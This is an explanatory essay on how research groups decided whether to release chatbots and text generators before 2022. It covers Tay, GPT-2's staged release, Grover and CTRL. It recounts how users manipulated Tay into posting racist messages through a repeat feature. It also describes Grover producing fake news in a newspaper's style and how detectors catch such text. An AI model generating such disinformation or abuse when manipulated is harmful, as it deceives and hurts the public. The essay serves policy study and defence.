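# How researchers decided whether to release chatbots and text generators before 2022, and whether they foresaw the harms

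## Chatbots, text generators and what it meant to release one

A text generator is a program that continues a piece of writing started by a user. A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation. From about 2015, researchers built both in much the same way, by training neural networks on very large collections of text. Each group that finished one had to decide what to release. Releasing one meant making it available outside the group that built it, as a downloadable file, code, a demonstration or a running service.

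The period from 2016 to 2021 begins with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, and ends about a year before OpenAI's ChatGPT made the chatbot a mass product. Several research groups in those years wrote down why they released a model or held one back. This section examines how they decided and whether they looked for the right harms. Judging their foresight needs some care, because a stronger product of 2023 could do damage that nobody could have done with a chatbot of 2019.

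### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network that takes a passage and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, researchers feed it text, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights so that the word that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Formally, the procedure looks for weights that make the sum of log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) as large as possible, where wₜ is the word at position t and the sum runs over the whole training text. The weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections between the artificial neurons, and a large model has billions of weights.

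Researchers can train a network to guess words using whatever text they can scrape from the internet, because the text already contains the answers and nobody has to label it. According to Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, the network learns syntax first, and to improve beyond that it has to learn something about the world that the text describes.

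A trained network only produces probabilities for the next word. A separate piece of code, the decoder, uses them to pick a word, adds it to the passage and runs the network again on the longer passage. No step in this loop checks whether a sentence is true or decent. The simplest decoder always picks the most likely word. Others track several candidate sentences at once, or pick words at random according to their probabilities, so that one opening line can lead to many different stories.

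### From scripts to Reddit

Early chatbots followed rules that their programmers could read in full. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, matched patterns in the user's sentence and rearranged the user's words into a reply.

Two Google researchers dropped most of the rules in *A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015). They trained a network to predict a reply, one word at a time, from the conversation so far. One version learned from a computer helpdesk's chat logs, another from 62 million sentences of film subtitles. The subtitle version could answer simple questions absent from its training text. It also told a user that it was a lawyer, then that it was a doctor when the user reworded the question. Vinyals and Le acknowledged that predicting the next word is a poor substitute for what people do in conversation.

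Researchers call such a system "end to end" because a single network turns the user's words into a reply, with no hand-built stage in between. It needs a great many conversations to learn from, and researchers found them on social media. *DailyDialog* (2017), which introduced a smaller, hand-labelled set of dialogues, reports that researchers had built training sets from posts and replies on Twitter, Reddit and the Chinese network Weibo, and that the dialogues in them were often noisy and short. Training sets kept growing. In *DialoGPT* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues at Microsoft trained a chatbot on 147 million exchanges from Reddit, dating from 2005 to 2017, and published the trained model and its training code.

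A neural network trained on internet conversations learns the insults in them. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) cites research showing that such models repeat the derogatory associations in their data and can amplify them, while their builders have little control over any particular reply. Filtering the data helps only partly. In one experiment the paper cites, a chatbot trained on filtered text produced less offensive language but still responded badly when users abused it. The usual evaluations would not have revealed these problems, because researchers graded chatbots on how human or how engaging they seemed, and a reply can score well on both and still hurt the person who reads it.

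### What there is to release

A finished model comes in several parts, and a group can publish some of them and keep the rest.

| What the group hands over | What a stranger can do with it |
|---|---|
| Paper | Learn the method and rebuild the model, given the skill, the data and the computing power |
| Training code | Repeat the training without working out every detail afresh; data and computing power are still necessary |
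| Training data | Examine what the model learned from, or train another model on it |
| Weights | Run the model in private, train it further on other text, remove any filter around it |
| Decoder | Get text out of the weights without writing that code |
| Demo | Try the model on a page that the developer controls |
| Hosted access | Put the model to regular use on the developer's servers, under the developer's rules |

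The weights matter most because they contain the result of training, the expensive part of the work, and because the developer cannot recall the file once other people have copied it. With hosted access, the developer keeps the file and can monitor how people use the model, limit how fast they use it, and block anyone who breaks the rules.

Researchers of the period had no settled names for these arrangements. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, supplied a set of names afterwards, by sorting systems from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access:

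- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use any part of the system. DeepMind's language model Gopher is an example.
- Gradual or staged: the developer publishes the system in steps and studies the risks in between, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019.
- Hosted: people type into an interface that the developer runs.
- Cloud-based or API: other people's programs can send requests to the model, and sometimes train it further, while the weights stay with the developer. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 in this way.
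- Downloadable: outsiders get the weights, but the developer withholds something else, such as the training data.
- Fully open: everything is available, data included. The volunteer collective EleutherAI published its model GPT-J on these terms.

A developer can also gate a model, giving access only to approved people. Solaiman considers gating unreliable for downloadable models because researchers share the files with one another. Every position on the scale involves a trade-off. A more open release lets outsiders audit and study the system, but the developer loses control over misuse. Keeping the system more closed improves that control but concentrates power in the few companies that can afford to build such systems. In 2018, most groups followed a single normal practice rather than choosing among the six options.

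### Why publishing everything was normal

AI researchers build their careers by publishing papers at a few large conferences. A typical paper reports an experiment in which researchers changed the usual way of training a model and measured how well it performed. The code records what they did, and no description of the model is as exact as the model itself. Researchers therefore put both on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and reviewers view this favourably. Shevlane found that colleagues generally expect researchers to share the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, when repeating the training would take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. Sharing brings researchers citations and standing but gives them no say in how others use the work. Some things were withheld, such as Google's and Facebook's in-house datasets, but danger to the public was not a recognised reason for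 withholding anything. AI systems left the laboratory as pieces of scientific knowledge, with what Shevlane called a kind of "diplomatic immunity".

There was also a strong scientific argument for openness. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites an attempt to reproduce the results of 255 papers, which succeeded for 63.5 per cent of them. The success rate was 85 per cent when the original authors helped and 4 per cent when they did not reply. When reproducing results depends so heavily on their authors' help, a field has good reason to want the code made public. For its 2019 meeting, NeurIPS, the largest of the conferences, expected but did not require code with accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to 74.4 per cent in 2019.

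Pineau and colleagues also list the objections they heard most often: some data were confidential, some software was proprietary, some experiments were too large for anyone to rerun, and people who copied code might copy its mistakes. None of the objections concerned what a stranger might do with the code. That year, OpenAI held back GPT-2 while the field's main conference was pushing its members toward release.

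### Tay

By then Microsoft had already had a public failure with Tay, a chatbot it launched on 23 March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft had trained Tay on anonymised public data and that it would get smarter the more people talked to it. Microsoft had some reason for confidence, because its earlier chatbot Xiaoice had been talking with 15 million people in China. In less than 24 hours Tay was posting racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down.

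Some users had set out to make this happen, and Microsoft spoke of a coordinated attack. The technology site Neowin reported that a user could tell Tay to repeat a sentence, and Tay would post it. But a writer for MIT Technology Review got a remark about rape out of Tay merely by teasing it about its taste in pop singers. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research apologised and said the team had built in a lot of filtering and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. Microsoft promised to bring Tay back only once it could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later, the company accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

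Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argued in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that Microsoft should have expected something of the kind. Their argument concerns what they call learning software, which changes its own program in response to its interactions. Ordinary software stays the same once a company ships it, and some people understand it well enough to trace an error to its cause. Learning software keeps changing, and even its developers cannot read a neural network well enough to trace its errors, so they cannot know what it will do in public. Miller and colleagues concluded that a developer must plan for bad behaviour in general, including failures that nobody could have named beforehand. They had been giving similar warnings since 2008, and in 2011 they had written that they wanted artificial agents to be "boringly predictable".

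They also said that Microsoft's staff should have checked Tay's messages before the public saw them, at least for the first day, and that Tay's early learning should have taken place in a controlled setting with volunteers. Beyond Tay, they wanted longer testing, review boards like those that vet university research on human subjects, and developers who would be frank about what they did not know.

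The argument fits Tay better than most later chatbots. A model like DialoGPT stops learning before its makers publish it, so users' insults don't change it. Even with Tay, users could make it repeat a sentence through an ordinary feature that didn't involve learning, and an afternoon of hostile testing would probably have exposed the problem. The point about understanding still holds, because a neural network is no easier to interpret when its weights are fixed. Tay was also easier to withdraw than a published model. Microsoft could switch it off because it ran on Microsoft's servers, but a group that publishes weights can't switch off the copies other people have downloaded.

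Tay became a standard example among chatbot researchers of what to avoid. Dinan and colleagues later named a class of failures after it, in which the chatbot itself produces the harmful content.

### The 2018 report on malicious use

People who worried about text generators tended to start from a different harm, deliberate misuse. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), published that February, was the first full treatment of this worry. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before, and its 26 authors came from universities, policy institutes and companies, including OpenAI. They covered hacking, armed drones, automated disinformation and fraudulent messages tailored to their victims. They left out unintended harms such as biased algorithms, on the ground that these had already received more attention, so a chatbot that insults people unprompted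 would have been outside their scope.

Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should sometimes "abstain from or merely delay publishing" a finding for security reasons. The precedent came from computer security, where someone who discovers a flaw in a program tells its maker first and the public later. They suggested studying risk assessment before publication in sensitive areas, sharing only among trusted organisations, and "central access licensing", which is hosted access with terms of use and limits on speed. They also described openness as a spectrum, from a vague account of a result to a trained model with tutorials. The less a group shares, the more skill and computing power others need to recreate the capability, which slows down criminals and honest researchers alike.

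They stressed the benefits of openness and did not recommend secrecy. They also warned against using the risk of misuse as an excuse for withholding work when the real motive was, for instance, to stay ahead of competitors. They doubted that restricting code could fully work, since some groups would not comply and a well-funded attacker could steal it. Some workshop participants thought the concentration of AI in a few organisations was a bigger threat than any misuse by outsiders.

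The comparison with computer security is weak in one respect. Security researchers delay publishing a flaw until the maker repairs it. No similar repair can stop people from being fooled by convincing false news that a model writes, so delaying the model's release helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare.

An OpenAI researcher who had helped write the report told Shevlane that "talk is cheap" on publication norms, and that doing something about them was harder. Soon after the report came out, OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, wrote in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. It first acted on this in February 2019, with GPT-2.

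## The case for staged release: OpenAI and GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish most of it. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, which its researchers found through links that Reddit users had rated well.

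The training method was ordinary, but the text was better than anything researchers had seen from such a model. In the best-known sample, which Shevlane reproduces, OpenAI's researchers typed two sentences about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued in the style of a news report, quoting experts including a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), explained that a good passage usually took a few tries. On subjects that came up often in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half the attempts were reasonable. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. With further training on Amazon reviews, it could write a review for a given star rating and type of product.

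The post listed four ways people might misuse such a model: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, mass-producing abusive or faked social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. OpenAI released only the smallest version of GPT-2, with code for generating text from it. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code.

### Inside OpenAI

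Shevlane interviewed several of the people involved and gave them pseudonyms. A senior member of OpenAI, whom he calls Cameron, said that release decisions there nearly always began with many staff trying out what the researchers had built. When they tried GPT-2 in 2018, they asked one another whether they had made "deep fakes for text", the written equivalent of computer-generated videos of real people. Most, including Cameron, were unsure what to think. Some urged him not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November. Another interviewee also mentioned the elections, because people had spread misinformation on Facebook in 2016 and 2018, and GPT-2 wrote fluent stories about things that had never happened.

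The model improved as training went on. Around the turn of the year, Cameron was in an airport generating fake news about Theresa May and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted samples on the company's internal chat and noted which ones the model had produced on the first attempt, so that nobody would think he had picked the best of many. His colleagues became more worried. At this point the evidence of danger was the reaction of people who had read many samples. Studies of whether ordinary readers believed the text came later.

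Then, in January 2019, Google published a post about a related design, Transformer-XL, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. Cameron and his colleagues were sure Google would not hold anything back because of risk. If Google published a similar model first, OpenAI would have nothing left to withhold and would lose the chance to influence how people talked about text generators.

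The staff also had a longer-term aim. Cameron expected AI to progress quickly and thought publication habits might matter a great deal in five years, so wanted researchers to start changing them while doing so would still "seem like a big joke". A member of the policy team, whom Shevlane calls Robin, agreed that the decision was partly symbolic. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that works on the safety of superintelligent AI, defended OpenAI's delay only as practice. He thought a machine for producing "babbling text" could do little harm compared with later systems.

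Both aims favoured holding GPT-2 back, but they call for different evidence. Learning that the model is harmless should change the mind of someone who wants to prevent misuse, but need not change the mind of someone who wants the field to practise caution, since a harmless model is the safest one to practise on. OpenAI was open about having both aims. In its February post, it called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and said that AI researchers would eventually have to deal with the question of what to publish. But it gave misuse as the reason for withholding the model, and researchers who decide that this first warning was exaggerated may pay less attention to the next.

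### Finding a danger that was also new

To use staged release, a developer has to find something its model can do that is risky and not yet widely available, because it gains nothing by withholding an ability that people can already get elsewhere. Shevlane calls this the identification problem. He considers GPT-2 an unusually good candidate, because other researchers were only just becoming able to generate text that coherent.

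Even so, many researchers disputed that GPT-2 was new. AI research tends to advance in small steps, partly because a large team that spends years on one project gets only one paper to share between its members. One researcher made fun of OpenAI on Twitter for finding danger in an improvement of 0.8 on a standard test that used Wikipedia articles. The test measures perplexity, which for a text of N words is

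exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) ).

Training tries to make this sum as large as possible, so lower perplexity means better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 17 is, on average, about as uncertain as someone choosing between 17 equally likely words. OpenAI reported a small fall on the Wikipedia articles, from 18.3 to 17.48. It also reported a fall from 99 to 8.6 on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, although the share of words it got right rose only from 59 to 63 per cent. A critic and a defender could each cite a number from the same table, but neither number settles the matter, because both tests score single words and it was whole pages of generated text that had alarmed OpenAI's staff.

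The search for something new also narrowed the dangers that OpenAI discussed. Besides writing text, language models can sort, search, translate and summarise it, and a government could use those abilities to monitor what its citizens write. Shevlane points out that GPT-2 was at best slightly better at such tasks than BERT, which Google had released in 2018. Withholding GPT-2 would therefore not have kept a surveillance tool from anybody. OpenAI concentrated on writing, where GPT-2 was clearly ahead.

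In his final chapter, Shevlane describes this as part of a general "distorting effect". He argues that people who set up a system for controlling research start with what they can control and work backwards to the risks that this control could reduce. OpenAI could control when it published each model, so it paid most attention to risks that a later date might reduce, including the four misuses. Some staff were also concerned about far more powerful AI in the future, which was not a risk of this kind. That concern had helped to motivate the process but had no formal place in it.

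OpenAI can hardly be blamed for leaving surveillance out of the decision, since delay would not have helped. But its four misuses did not cover everything that could go wrong with language models. For example, the February post mentioned "biased" language as a concern, yet each of the four misuses involves a person who intends to deceive or abuse somebody. Delaying a release does not remove the prejudices that a model has learned from its training text. OpenAI dealt with these mainly through research and a model card, a short document on the model's limits and proper uses. *Open Source AI* (Vincent, 2020), a teaching case on the release, quotes the card's advice against putting GPT-2 into systems that interact with people unless somebody has first studied the biases relevant to that use.

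Warning that a model is dangerously capable also draws attention to how capable it is. Many university researchers already thought that company laboratories took too much credit for advances in AI, and some of them saw OpenAI's warning as advertising. Shevlane thinks a laboratory in this position can hardly avoid the suspicion, because the new ability that creates the risk also earns the laboratory credit.

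### Why stages

In February nobody at OpenAI had publicly promised to release the larger models. The company said only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months. The term "staged release" appeared in May, in an update to OpenAI's original post. The pauses between releases were meant to give people time to study the models and discuss their implications for society.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gave OpenAI's fullest account of its reasoning. Larger versions of GPT-2 wrote coherent text more reliably, so they were more useful to someone with bad intentions. By publishing the small versions first, OpenAI could use what it learned from them to decide about the large ones. This would also give other researchers time to work on defences, and the public time to get used to trusting what it read a little less.

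Shevlane relates this to a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, its makers can still change course but do not know its effects. By the time they know, the technology has spread too far for them to do much about it. Staged release is an attempt to learn faster and spread the technology more slowly. It can only work if the developer controls the spread, and OpenAI conceded from the start that other groups had the skill to reproduce its results. It argued that withholding the model would still limit how many organisations did so at first, and would give researchers more time to discuss the consequences.

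OpenAI completed the sequence in just under nine months.

| Stage in 2019 | Parameters | Published or shared at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and decoder |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes; access to the two larger models for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report by Solaiman and colleagues; a model-sharing agreement that other organisations could copy |
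| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text; revised version of the report |

The early documents list different sizes for the smaller models: 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. OpenAI later explained on its code page that these counts were wrong.

The timing of release gave OpenAI more control over GPT-2 than the licence did. The small model came with a standard open-source licence, which lets people copy, alter and sell the software. OpenAI added a request that they use GPT-2 responsibly and say when it had written something. Shevlane doubts that anyone could enforce this request, and he knew of no attempt by OpenAI to do so. Robin told him that OpenAI had considered using licences against misuse, but that no company can enforce a licence everywhere, least of all against an authoritarian government.

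### What OpenAI weighed

In the May update OpenAI set out what it had considered before releasing the second model:

- how easily different kinds of user could get coherent text from each size, and how much of the work a person still had to do;
- how likely other groups were to build and publish something similar, and when;
- signs of how people were using GPT-2 already, and experts' guesses about uses that nobody could see;
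- demonstrations of possible misuse, such as the review generator;
- how much people wanted the model for good purposes;
- the opinions of outside experts and of people with a stake in the decision.

These factors are sensible, but OpenAI did not say how much each one counted or what result would have stopped a release, so an outsider could not have used the list to predict the decision. The company said it was still uncertain about some of the answers. It judged the second model riskier than the first but much less risky than the largest, and believed that many others could already train something as good. As in February, the decision depended on how much a release would add to what people could get anyway.

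The staff were less comfortable in private. Cameron recalled that in April a colleague on the policy team had "successfully freaked me out" by pointing out that they were far from having enough research to make good decisions.

### Who might misuse it, and who was watching

Solaiman and colleagues sorted malicious users into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier included people with little skill and little money, who might act out of ideology or curiosity. The researchers cited the users who had goaded Tay, a case that shows unskilled people can still cause trouble. The middle tier included people who could program well enough to build a harmful product, such as a tool for filling websites with spam. The top tier included skilled and well-funded groups, often working for a state, that pursue an aim over years. Security specialists call these groups advanced persistent threats.

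OpenAI's staff looked for signs of misuse on public websites and anonymous forums, including some where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, though these people showed little understanding of machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage in February, and it had died down by the second release in May. Programmers had by then connected GPT-2 to Reddit and the chat service Discord. Someone could have misused these connections, but the staff thought it would take time to build a complete malicious tool that way. They saw no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse.

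This is modest evidence about the lower two tiers, because people with little skill tend to ask for help in public. They are also the people for whom a published model makes the most difference, since they could not train one themselves. It is very weak evidence about the top tier. Solaiman and colleagues said that state-backed groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, and were also the hardest to observe. They knew that several governments had experimented with the model. They said that tracking such groups was a job for governments and specialised companies, and that OpenAI could help by working with outside researchers. That division of labour was fair, but it left OpenAI deciding on each release without knowing what the most capable users were doing.

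Withholding the model would not have stopped more capable users for long. OpenAI acknowledged in its final announcement that it could not be aware of all threats, and that determined people could build such models without its help. The case for staged release therefore depends mostly on less capable users, whom OpenAI could slow down and, to some extent, observe.

Monitoring had another weakness, which reading more forums would not have fixed. To decide whether to release larger models, staff were watching how people used the smaller ones. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as text generators became more reliable and coherent. If so, a spammer might ignore a poor model but use a good one, and a lack of misuse of the poor model would not have shown that the better one was safe to release. The difference in quality between the public model and the full model was greatest in the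 spring, when only the smallest version was public. By November, people had been able to use the 774-million-parameter version for more than two months, and its text was close in quality to the full model's.

### Lending the model to partners

Studying the large models directly was the obvious way to avoid guessing from the small ones. OpenAI arranged for four outside groups to do this before the public had access. In its August post, OpenAI described what each was working on:

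- Cornell University: whether disinformation written by a language model takes people in.
- The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism: how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2 online.
- The University of Oregon: biases in what GPT-2 writes.
- The University of Texas at Austin: whether statistical methods can still detect GPT-2's text after someone has trained the model further on a particular kind of writing.

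Partners signed an agreement to receive the model, used it through a secure interface, or did both. The agreement limited each partner to an approved research project. Partners could not share the model or use it commercially, and they had to keep OpenAI informed of their work and let the company review papers for safety before publication. Solaiman and colleagues reported that each agreement took a lot of negotiation, and OpenAI published a general version for other laboratories to use as a starting point.

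By design, two of the four groups studied people more than software. Robin told Shevlane that AI researchers could help a great deal with detecting machine-written text, but that nobody in their field had a clue how someone might use it "in East Africa to topple governments", while experts on disinformation did. This is a good reason to include such experts, but it does not explain why there were only four groups. Shevlane concludes that OpenAI weakened its own system by sharing so little of the research. Technical researchers who wanted to study the larger models mostly had to wait for the public release, and some built their own instead.

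The terms also gave OpenAI considerable influence over the evidence about its own model, since it chose the partners, approved their projects and saw their papers early. Nothing in the record suggests it suppressed a result, and several of the findings it published were unwelcome.

### The final release

OpenAI released the full model on 5 November 2019. Its announcement listed five findings, two of which favoured publication. Readers in the Cornell study found the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version already public, and OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The other three were closer to warnings: extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, software could not yet detect its text reliably enough to work alone, and the field had no agreed way to study bias. OpenAI also saw the detection problem as a reason to publish, because researchers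 could use the full model to build better detectors, though it admitted that publishing its own detector would also help people evade detection. Solaiman and colleagues added that the good uses people had found for the smaller models, and what the staff had learned from partners, had encouraged the staff.

By then, other groups had published models of similar size. Cameron conceded to Shevlane that this had contributed to the decision. OpenAI said in its announcement that larger models had come out since August, but that it had kept to its plan so that the field would have an example of a full staged release.

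OpenAI's comparison with the previous version was reasonable in November. The 774-million-parameter model was already public, so withholding the full one could prevent only the additional harm it made possible. But a developer who always reasons this way can end up releasing a model of any size, if each step is small enough. The more important choice had come in August, when OpenAI released a model that readers would find nearly as convincing as the largest. OpenAI wrote that month that research on how readily people believed machine-written text had made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". It still planned to publish the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the new version changed its mind.

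OpenAI first withheld GPT-2 because it did not know what people would do with it. Six months later, in August, it intended to publish the model unless somebody found a reason not to, which shifted the burden of proof to those who opposed release. OpenAI's defenders can reply that a delay has to end some time, and that OpenAI was already losing control of the decision because others were making copies. By November the staged release could still serve as an example to other laboratories, but it could no longer keep a model of that size from anyone who wanted one.

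## The case for open release: study, defence and access

OpenAI delayed publication as a precaution, but its critics thought that withholding a model was risky too. Researchers who have only a paper must rely on the tests it reports, while anyone who has the weights can run other tests, examine the network's insides and find faults that the developer missed or preferred not to look for. The critics also believed that defenders needed published models more than attackers did. A government or a rich propagandist can pay to train a text generator, but most researchers who might learn to detect its output cannot. If a few companies own all the models, they also decide who may study them and how much the public learns about the dangers.

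### The first arguments over GPT-2

Two Stanford students debated whether OpenAI should release GPT-2 in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI research. Hugh Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as edited photographs. He argued that governments have to restrict bombs because knowing about them protects nobody, whereas deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could deceive people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let anyone do this, and Zhang thought society had come through thirty years of it relatively unscathed. He expected people to become sceptical of machine-written text in the same way. He also thought GPT-2 wrote too badly to be dangerous, and pointed to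 its unicorn story, which named the animals after their distinctive horn but then described them as having four horns.

Eric Zelikman (2019), in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, was more worried about short comments, in which such slips hardly matter. A company or government that wants to fake public support for a cause (astroturfing) has to pay people to write comments or post the same few repeatedly. Nearly identical wording had exposed a flood of fake comments in favour of ending American net-neutrality rules. With GPT-2, someone could produce any number of comments, all different. Zelikman doubted that people could adapt as they had to Photoshop, because they communicate mainly in words and use pictures as support. They might have to give up anonymous accounts, trust only people they knew, or write longer texts than a machine could, and he found all these options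 unappealing.

Zelikman has the stronger argument about short comments. A reader who knows about Photoshop can doubt one suspicious picture, but astroturfing deceives through the number of comments, and a reader who learns to doubt them will also doubt those written by real people.

Zhang and Zelikman were closer on what OpenAI should do. Zhang accepted a short delay for especially dangerous deceptive technologies, provided OpenAI committed to a date. Zelikman would have supported a fixed delay if he had believed lawmakers and researchers would use the time. He expected someone to publish a copy within months anyway. He suggested lending the model to non-profit institutions under contract for specific research.

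The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI should have withheld GPT-2 but criticised how it had done so. OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before the announcement, and headlines about a robot apocalypse followed. Academics had no such access, so they could not check the danger or work on reducing it. The EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with computer security, where researchers delay disclosing a flaw until it can be repaired, because GPT-2 had no repair to wait for. It expected the risk to grow during a delay, as powerful institutions copied the research while the public remained poorly informed.

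The EFF's argument about power would hold even if GPT-2 were harmful. Companies already had commercial reasons to keep their data and code private, and the custom of openness was one of the few pressures on them to publish. If OpenAI made it respectable to withhold a model, others could do so for convenience. This fear was reasonable, but publishing weights only partly addresses it, because a university that downloads a model can study and adapt it but still lacks the computing power to build the next one.

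### Grover, a fake-news generator built for defence

In May 2019, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, put the defence argument into practice. They built a fake news generator called Grover to learn how to detect its output (*Defending Against Neural Fake News*). Security researchers call this threat modelling, which means working out what an attacker could do before an attacker does it.

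Grover had the same design as GPT-2, and its largest version also had 1.5 billion parameters. The team trained it on 120 gigabytes of news from 5,000 websites. It could generate any of an article's five fields (website, date, authors, headline and body) from the others. Someone who entered the New York Times's web address and a headline linking vaccines to autism would get an article in that newspaper's style, and could then ask for an invented author and a more convincing headline.

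The team paid people online to rate 100 articles of each kind. Grover's imitations of reputable news scored below real news, but when Grover rewrote articles from propaganda sites, their average score for trustworthiness rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. The raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, not whether they believed it.

Zellers and colleagues then trained several language models as detectors, giving each one 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people. The detectors judged new articles one at a time, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. According to the paper's summary, Grover identified its own articles with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 73 per cent for the best existing alternatives. The detailed results, in per cent, show how much accuracy depended on model size.

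| Detector | Against Grover with 124 million parameters | Against Grover with 355 million | Against Grover with 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover, 1.5 billion | 99.8 | 98.7 | 91.6 |
| Grover, 355 million | 98.7 | 91.0 | 79.5 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 88.0 | 77.2 | 70.1 |
| BERT, 340 million | 93.7 | 78.9 | 68.0 |

Against the largest generator, the 355-million-parameter Grover beat detectors of similar size by at least nine points, but the 124-million version beat its rivals by only about four. Much of the 92 per cent came from using a detector as large as the generator. This is a good argument for publishing large models, because a defender with only a small one detects generated text less accurately. It also means that an attacker who trains a model larger than any public one has the advantage.

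Grover could recognise its own writing because its decoder left traces. At each step, the decoder chose only among the likeliest next words, which together made up a share p of the total probability. People sometimes use less likely words. The chance that a human text of n words contains none of them is pⁿ, which for p = 0.96 is below 2 per cent after 100 words. A detector that assigns nearly the same probabilities as the generator can more easily detect that these words are missing. Letting the decoder choose from all words did not prevent detection, because the text then drifted further from human writing as the article went on.

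The method detects machine-written text but does not check facts. It also works best with samples from the particular attacker. When the researchers' only machine-written articles were 16 to 256 from the largest Grover model, their detector did little better than guessing. Adding articles from the next-largest model raised accuracy to about 78 per cent. In this case, a published model helped the defence even though the attacker was using a stronger one.

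The Grover team published its training code, the smaller generators and detectors of every size, and sent the largest generator to more than 30 research groups that applied. In *Why We Released Grover* (2019), the lead author, Rowan Zellers, argued that existing generators wrote too poorly and needed too much human direction to do significant damage. He put the cost of the largest Grover at $35,000, which matches the paper's figures of $10,000 for collecting the data and $25,000 for training. A serious attacker could afford a bigger model, so Zellers wanted researchers to prepare by studying this one. He thought an interface restricted enough to stop misuse would also stop useful research.

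Zellers told Shevlane that "the biggest danger" was not releasing the model. He said he had kept the largest version from the general public partly to avoid annoying researchers who disagreed. He vetted applicants largely by searching for their names on Google. He admitted in his essay that his team had made the rules on its own, and called for shared rules that would discourage people from publishing attacks without defences. In September 2019 the team let anyone download the largest model, reasoning that several similar models were already public.

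The detectors were a weaker safeguard than readers might infer from the 92 per cent. The team warned on its project page, *Grover* (2019), that the model was "not a panacea", that its accuracy might fall in practice, and that mistakes in either direction could have serious consequences. *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) cites later research in which neither Grover nor GPT-2 could accurately detect fake reviews.

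### CTRL and its code of conduct

Researchers who thought OpenAI was exaggerating often pointed out that GPT-2 was hard to steer, which made it of little use to a propagandist. In September 2019 the software company Salesforce published *CTRL*, a model built to be steered. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained the model, which had 1.63 billion parameters, on 140 gigabytes of text, with a label in front of each passage to show where it came from. The model learned what text was likely to follow each label. Given the prompt "A knife", it wrote a customer review under one label and a horror story under another.

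They could also use the model in reverse, to estimate which sources were most likely to contain a given sentence, and proposed this as a way to study what the model had learned. The method was fragile. Adding a full stop to "Global warming is a lie" changed the list of sources.

In its announcement, *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* (2019), Salesforce said that researchers needed access to such tools to guard against their misuse, as in information security. Keskar and colleagues added that science depends on openness, and that scientists' voluntary bans had a poor record of controlling technologies with many uses. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) noted that Salesforce's chief scientist, Richard Socher, had first criticised OpenAI's delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. When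 his own team published one, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness. Since he favoured publication either way, it is hard to see what evidence of danger would have changed his mind.

Salesforce had the plan reviewed by external members of its ethics council and by experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies together with other organisations. Keskar and colleagues also imagined how people might misuse the model, using a draft list of questions from the Partnership. These included how a science-fiction author would turn the research into a dystopian story and which communities the technology would harm. The researchers considered what was possible instead of estimating what was probable, because formal risk assessment had often missed the most important effects of past inventions. This approach widens the search for harms but gives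 no way to weigh them. Their paper describes none of the scenarios and names no finding that would have stopped the release.

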